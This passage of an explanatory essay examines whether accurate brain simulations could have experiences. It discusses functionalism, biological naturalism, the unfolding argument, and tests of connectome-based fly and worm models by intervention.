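But beliefs with the same structural causes can differ in truth. The simulated Dave says that his heart is made of muscle, for the same structural reasons as Dave, although the computer contains no muscle. Perhaps his word "muscle" refers to simulated muscle, in which case he is right. But then his word "experience" might refer to a simulated state that nobody feels.

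Functionalists can reply that Dave is able to check what his heart is made of, since a scan would give a different result if it were plastic. But if his experience of red depended on something beyond his brain's organisation, no check would tell him whether he had that experience, because he would reach the same conclusion either way. Yet most people think they know they are in pain much more directly than they know what their hearts are made of.

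Lerchner would deny that Dave is right by luck. On his view, experience is physical, so Dave's experience causes his words, while only voltages cause the simulation's words. The third step then fails, because the full explanation of Dave's words includes his experience.

This is the best reply a biological naturalist has, but it doesn't fully remove the difficulty. A mercury thermometer and a digital one can both show 20 degrees. Mercury helps cause one of the readings, but neither reading is evidence of what the thermometer is made of. Similarly, metabolism may help cause Dave's words, but that doesn't make them evidence that experience needs metabolism. Dave can know that he has an experience, but he can't tell by introspection whether a system with the same organisation and a different constitution would lack it.

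A critic can also explain the simulation's supposed mistake by its history. Programmers copied its organisation from a person who had experiences, so it would talk about experience even if it had none, much as a photocopied diary describes a holiday. But this history doesn't explain why Dave's own beliefs about experience are accurate. Evolution shaped human brains through their effects on behaviour, so if experience depends on something that could be absent without changing behaviour, selection would not have favoured true beliefs about experience over false ones.

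Illusionists instead think that experience, as people usually conceive of it, doesn't exist, and that the brain only represents itself as having it. Dave and the simulation would then be making the same mistake. This view treats the two alike, as functionalists want, but it requires denying what seems most obvious to Dave, that he has experiences.

The argument applies only to systems that talk about experience for the same structural reasons as we do, which excludes a recording of Dave's voice or a lookup table. Shiller warns that we can't rely on what large language models say about their feelings. The argument gives us no reason to, since they learned to produce such sentences from human writing, not by copying the brain processes that lead people to say them.

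## What evidence could show that a simulation has captured what matters?

The accurate simulation of Dave's brain exists only in a thought experiment. The simulations researchers can actually run model a fly's brain, a mouse's cortex or the choices people make in psychology experiments. We can check what these get right without first deciding whether they feel anything.

A simulation can match a creature's behaviour or recordings of its neurons, or it can predict what happens when an experimenter interferes with the creature. Correct predictions about interference are the most direct evidence that the simulation shares the creature's causal structure, and much stronger evidence than matching behaviour, because causal structure includes what would happen if someone changed one of the creature's states.

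### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Biologists have mapped the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a model of this network to a simulated fly. Sensors in the fly's body measured the positions of its legs, and random connections passed these signals to the model's sensory neurons. The team then trained an artificial neural network to turn the activity of the model's motor neurons into leg movements like those of real flies.

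The resulting creature walks much like a fly, with realistic joint angles and leg coordination, although worms have no legs. Brunton and colleagues conclude that we learn nothing about either animal from the model. They think a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's network, because only the network they added was trained.

According to The Transmitter's *digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models*, Brunton posted the work in response to Eon Systems, a company that had announced two weeks earlier that it had "uploaded" a fly brain. In Eon's video, a simulated fly walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a more modest achievement. A published model of the fly's brain influences what the body does, but separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the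 legs. The team set by hand how strongly a few neurons affect steering and speed. The simulated fly's vision has little effect on its behavior.

More demonstrations followed in September 2026, when *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) publicised a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. People connected models based on the map to video games, including one in which players slash at blocks in time to music. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could locate didn't run a full loop from the senses to movement. The music game demonstration's creator said it worked only on the one track it had trained on. Viewers couldn't have learned this from the video, but testing the model on a second song would have revealed it.

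Human behaviour raises the same problem. In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues presented Centaur, a language model fitted to more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In nearly all of the experiments, it predicted new participants' choices better than specialised psychological models did. Jeffrey Bowers and other critics objected that it matches people's behaviour without matching the mechanism that produces it. For example, people can usually repeat back about seven digits, but Centaur could recall more than 200. Centaur may still be useful for predicting choices, but a model with such a different memory hasn't captured how people think.

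### The same activity with different causes

Matching the activity of every neuron is not enough to show that a simulation has captured what matters, because a recording of that activity would match too. This is a problem even though the test covers what happens inside the system. *Does neural computation feel like something?* describes a case that is even harder for this test.

The paper describes a simulation of a tiny visual system with two inputs and five neurons. A green light turned on both inputs and made all five neurons fire, while a red light turned on one input and made only one fire. The researchers recorded the neurons' voltages during the green light, then attached a simulated voltage clamp to each neuron, which compares the neuron's voltage with a target and injects current to correct any difference. With the recorded voltages as targets, the clamps made all five neurons fire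 even when the light was red.

They then showed the green light again with the clamps still on. The neurons followed the recording by themselves, so the clamps injected no current. Every voltage was the same as it would have been without them. Yet the network could no longer respond differently to red, because the clamps would have overridden any activity that differed from the recording.

This case is meant as an objection to computational functionalism, like the idle wire described earlier. It also shows that a perfect match of activity in one run doesn't establish a match of causal structure. A researcher would have to change the light or a neuron to find out whether the clamps were controlling the network.

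### Predicting what a fly will do

The best example of testing a brain model by intervention comes from Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. Their model has about 127,400 neurons, and its roughly 50 million connections come from a map of an adult fly's brain. The model is coarse-grained, with neurons of the simplest kind, which only add up inputs, leak charge and fire. It leaves out the shapes of neurons, direct electrical connections between them, hunger and slow chemical signals. The team could adjust only one number, the strength per synapse.

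In their largest test, Shiu and colleagues activated 106 types of neuron one at a time, both in the model and in living flies, where they used light. They checked whether activating each type made the fly extend its proboscis, or feeding tube.

| | Proboscis moved | Proboscis did not move |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted movement | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no movement | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, but always predicting no movement would have been right for 92 of them, or 87%. The stronger evidence is that the model found 10 of the 14 types that do move the proboscis, with only one false alarm. Across all 164 predictions that the team could test, the model was right 91% of the time, or 84% excluding this experiment.

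The model also predicted that one group of taste neurons would discourage feeding, though not enough to stop a fly from eating very sweet food. Experiments on living flies confirmed both predictions, even though earlier work had suggested that these neurons attract flies to weakly salty food. With the real connection strengths, activating the model's sugar-sensing neurons made the feeding motor neuron fire in all 100 simulations. When the team randomly shuffled those strengths, it fired in only 1 of 100.

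The model's mistakes are just as useful. It failed to predict that a cell type called Usnea helps start feeding. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea uses neuropeptides, slow chemical signals that the model leaves out. They targeted the Usnea cells alone, suppressing a gene needed to make neuropeptides, and the flies behaved as if those cells were silent. The model's coarse-graining had left out something that mattered for feeding, and an ordinary experiment provided evidence that it was neuropeptide signaling.

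In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to 172,433 neurons in the brain and nerve cord. They kept Shiu's settings and didn't train the network. They wrote down their criteria for success before testing 15 pathways with known roles, and seven met them.

They also put the network in a simulated body and measured how many of 32 sources of odour each fly could reach.

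| Version | Share of sources reached |
|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 95% |
| Rewired, with the same number of connections for each neuron | 18% |
| Random walk at the fly's speed | 7% |
| Same leg commands replayed with the senses off | 2% |

The rewired network's low score shows that the measured wiring contributed to the fly's performance, which was not shown for the worm-brained fly. The replay's low score shows that the fly was responding to odours and not repeating a lucky route.

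But the model can reach the odour without working as a fly does. Stronger signals to the legs on one side turn the simulated fly away from that side, whereas the steering neurons that produce those signals turn a real fly towards it. Another pathway, which triggers escape jumps, failed in the model because it relies partly on an electrical connection that the wiring map omits. When Minnick and colleagues added a substitute for that connection by hand, the signal got through.

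### How much of a brain is enough?

Other teams have concentrated on size and detail. In late 2025, researchers at the Allen Institute and Japan's University of Electro-Communications announced a simulation of an entire mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku, with about nine million neurons and 26 billion connections. Running a model this large doesn't show that it is right. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) notes that computers can now run spiking models of a whole hemisphere, but that these models rest on many assumptions and take so much computation that researchers struggle to explore their settings, fit them to an individual or interpret the results. The simple fly model is better supported as an account of causes, because researchers have checked what happens when they interfere with it.

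How much detail a model needs also depends on what it has to do. Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), in *ApproxBrain*, removed neurons from fly models to see how few could still perform a task. A circuit of 148 neurons was enough for a walking rhythm, but removing any one of three neurons in the middle of the circuit stopped it from working. Changing the task changed which neurons were necessary. The best circuits for two tasks used 11 neurons between them and shared only three, not counting the input and output neurons that the team always kept.

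Whether a simulation counts as a success also depends on what researchers measure. Mahdavi and colleagues note that the walking circuit reportedly keeps the rhythm but loses the link between the strength of the stimulus and the speed of the steps. A researcher who measured only the rhythm would conclude that the circuit captures walking and miss the problem with speed. Mahdavi and colleagues stress that all their results are about models, so the results don't show which neurons a living fly could do without.

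Researchers can settle such disagreements about walking or memory by specifying which abilities they care about and testing for them. They can't do this for experience, because the only measure of it that everyone accepts is what people report, and an accurate simulation would give the same reports.

### The unfolding argument

According to some theories, including integrated information theory and recurrent processing theory, experience depends on how the parts of a system affect one another. Under recurrent processing theory, we see something consciously when later stages of vision send signals back to earlier ones. Feedforward systems, in which signals travel in only one direction, have no experience under either theory.

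Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) argue in *The Unfolding Argument* that no experiment can support such a theory, because a feedforward network can give the same outputs as a recurrent one, as the unfolded circuit described earlier did. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) adds that the outputs can match exactly.

1. Scientists study experience through physical measurements, which they ultimately base on people's reports.
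2. For any recurrent system, there could be a feedforward system that gives the same outputs for the same inputs.
3. No experiment can tell the two systems apart without looking inside them.
4. Scientists can't assume in advance that some kind of internal activity indicates experience, because the link between brain activity and experience is what they are trying to discover.
5. So a theory that says only the recurrent system has experiences is either false or impossible to test.

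Doerig and colleagues imagine a surgeon who replaces the part of a patient's brain that processes sound with a feedforward implant. The implant receives and sends the same spikes as the original tissue, so the rest of the brain works as before, and the patient still says that she enjoys the sound of rain. If she does hear it, feedback wasn't necessary for hearing it, and nothing she says or does could ever support a theory that implies she doesn't.

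Stimulating the brain directly doesn't help, because Doerig and colleagues count an electrode or a magnetic pulse as one more input. A builder who knew which stimulation the experimenters would use could design the feedforward system to respond the same way.

Defenders of integrated information theory accept much of this. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, an earlier statement of the theory, gives its own example of a conscious network and an unconscious one that behave identically over at least four steps. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* agrees that an unconscious system could reproduce anything a conscious one does, and treats this as a consequence of the theory rather than a reason to reject it.

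The argument also affects some functionalists. Under Kanai and Ma's definition of shared organisation, a recurrent machine and an unfolded one have different organisations. Anyone who claims that only the recurrent machine has experiences can't use reports to support that claim either.

### Can scientists look inside?

Some critics doubt that an unfolded brain would be a convincing substitute. *Integrated world modeling theory expanded* notes that unfolded networks tend to respond differently from the originals when someone interferes with them, and can't repair themselves. It also suggests that unfolding a human brain for a few hundred milliseconds might take more than astronomical resources. That seems too pessimistic for a model that updates once a millisecond, since the simplest method needs one copy of the network per step, or 300 copies for 300 milliseconds. An hour-long experiment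 would need 3.6 million copies, which is impractical but possible in principle.

*A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) adds that a fixed system, such as a lookup table, can't replace one that keeps learning if the test includes learning. The substitute would also have to learn, or its builder would have to know in advance what the original would learn.

These replies are reasonable, but they don't help with digital simulations, because a brain model can include feedback, learning and the effects of damage. *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* (Herzog, Schurger and Doerig, 2022) includes a version of the argument that replaces the feedforward system with a robot whose brain is a computer simulation. The robot would make the same reports as the person, so experiments based on reports couldn't support a theory on which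 only the person is conscious.

A more general objection is that the unfolding argument would also make theories that explain experience by an algorithm unscientific. Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023), in *When philosophical nuance matters*, point out that different algorithms can also give identical outputs. For example, a program could add 7 to its input, subtract 7 and then carry on as before. A less trivial case is Blockhead, Ned Block's imaginary robot that answers every question by looking up the answer in a huge table. If we can't use reports to distinguish a recurrent brain from a feedforward one, we can't use them to distinguish a thinking person from Blockhead either.

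According to one functionalist theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it through a "global workspace". Usher and colleagues report that Herzog and his co-authors, replying to a similar objection, said that if we define a workspace by its function, a lookup table with the same function has one too. Usher and colleagues think this comes close to behaviourism, the view that having a mind is just being disposed to behave in certain ways. That is a problem for most functionalists, who want to say that Blockhead has no mind.

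*Falsification and consciousness* (2020) argues that if scientists infer experience only from reports or behaviour, then replacing a system with one that gives the same reports but works differently inside would refute most current theories of consciousness. It attributes the problem to this way of inferring experience rather than to the theories.

Usher and colleagues would therefore drop the fourth premise and let evidence from inside the brain count. Suppose researchers use a magnetic pulse to disrupt feedback in a volunteer's visual cortex, and she says the picture disappeared. They can repeat the test with other methods or on themselves. The results would support the view that human vision needs feedback, which no one had to assume at the start. The researchers trust her report because she has no reason to lie, her ability to report is intact, and her brain is similar to theirs.

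This works well for people, but it is hard to extend to a simulation. A simulated brain may have the same organisation as the volunteer's but be made of completely different material. The two sides disagree about whether it is similar enough for us to trust its reports. Usher and colleagues recommend that, for now, scientists test theories on humans rather than on systems very different from us.

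Herzog and colleagues raise another objection to integrated information theory. They argue that the theory is founded on reports about experience, but if it were true, a system's reports could be completely disconnected from its experience, so we couldn't trust them. A defender could answer that the theory starts from each person's own experience, not from reports. This answer protects the starting point but doesn't provide an experiment that would convince anyone else.

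### What biology is made of and what it does

Klatzmann and Doerig apply the same reasoning to biological naturalism, which they divide into two types. According to Type A, a machine could process information in every way that living tissue can, but only living tissue has experiences. On this view, whether a system has experiences depends on a difference like the one between an AND gate made with electric circuits and one made with water pipes. According to Type B, biology matters because it allows a kind of information processing that other materials can't provide.

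Klatzmann and Doerig think that only Type B can be tested. Its supporters have to show that some ability is unique to living things and that experience depends on it. Klatzmann and Doerig say that research so far tends to address only one of these requirements. For instance, experiments have linked consciousness to the way dendrites combine signals, but nobody has shown that a machine couldn't combine signals that way.

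They also describe a good test. A theorist who thinks chaos in the brain matters, for example, might predict that people are conscious only while their brain activity is in a certain part of its attractor, and then check. Confirming the prediction wouldn't necessarily count against computational functionalism, because experience could consist in processing information even if only living things can do that processing.

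The coarse-graining objection can take either form, depending on which detail the objector has in mind.

| Detail | Can it change what anyone reports? | What experiments based on reports can show |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a 1 in a working chip is at 0.82 V or 0.97 V | No | Nothing about experience |
| Adenosine in the brain, if the model omits it | Yes | The model needs to include its effects |
| Whether adenosine is real or accurately simulated | No | Nothing about experience |

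Caffeine blocks adenosine, so a brain model without adenosine can't predict how alert volunteers will say they feel after researchers give them caffeine. The objector is right that such a model leaves out something important. This is a Type B objection, at least in spirit, because it concerns what adenosine does.

Suppose the modellers add adenosine, and the simulated volunteer then responds to simulated caffeine just as the real one does. The objector can still say that only real adenosine counts, but that changes the objection from Type B to Type A. The experiment that supported the original objection doesn't support the new one, because it showed only that adenosine's effects matter.

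A detail can change what a person says only by changing the signals that reach the muscles of the mouth and throat. So if people's reports show that a detail matters to experience, they also show that a model without it will get some of those signals wrong. The modellers can then add the detail, unless no digital machine can approximate its effects.

### Visual implants and replaced brain parts

Klatzmann and Doerig mention a real case that resembles these thought experiments. Researchers placed electrodes in the visual cortex of a blind patient and produced simple visual experiences, which they knew about from the patient's descriptions. Other researchers have used similar implants to produce more detailed images in monkeys. According to Klatzmann and Doerig, because the implant isn't biological, someone who holds a Type A view must always wonder whether such a patient is reporting experiences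 that aren't there.

The implant's electrodes stimulate living neurons, and the rest of the patient's visual cortex is still there. A biological naturalist can say that this tissue produces the experience and that the electrodes only provide input, much as the eyes used to. So the implant shows that an artificial signal can lead to an experience, which hardly anyone denies, but it doesn't show that a chip could have one.

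A chip that replaced the tissue would be a better test. Klatzmann and Doerig imagine a patient with a digital chip in place of a part of the brain crucial for consciousness. As in Chalmers's gradual replacement, the patient's behaviour and reports stay the same. Chalmers concluded that such a patient is probably conscious, but Klatzmann and Doerig conclude only that no experiment could support the claim that the experience has gone.

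We could still learn something from real replacements that fail. If a chip copied every spike of the tissue it replaced and the patient then said that colours looked dull, the chip must have left out something that affects the rest of the brain, perhaps an electric field or a chemical signal, and engineers could look for it. But if the patient reported no change, a functionalist would say that the chip had preserved the experience, and a supporter of Type A would say it had preserved only the reports.

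Klatzmann and Doerig admit that Type A could be true. If nobody can test a claim, scientists have good reason to spend their time on other questions, but the claim may still be true. For example, Julius Caesar had either an odd or an even number of hairs on his head when he died, although we will never know which.

The difficulty also affects both sides. As with dancing qualia, unchanged reports favour neither view, so functionalists can't treat the failure to find a difference as proof that there is none. They have to rely on arguments like fading qualia, or on the view that a theory is simpler if it doesn't add a difference that has no effects. A biological naturalist can reply that all the conscious beings we know of are alive. Klatzmann and Doerig answer that they all live on Earth too, and nobody thinks consciousness requires that.
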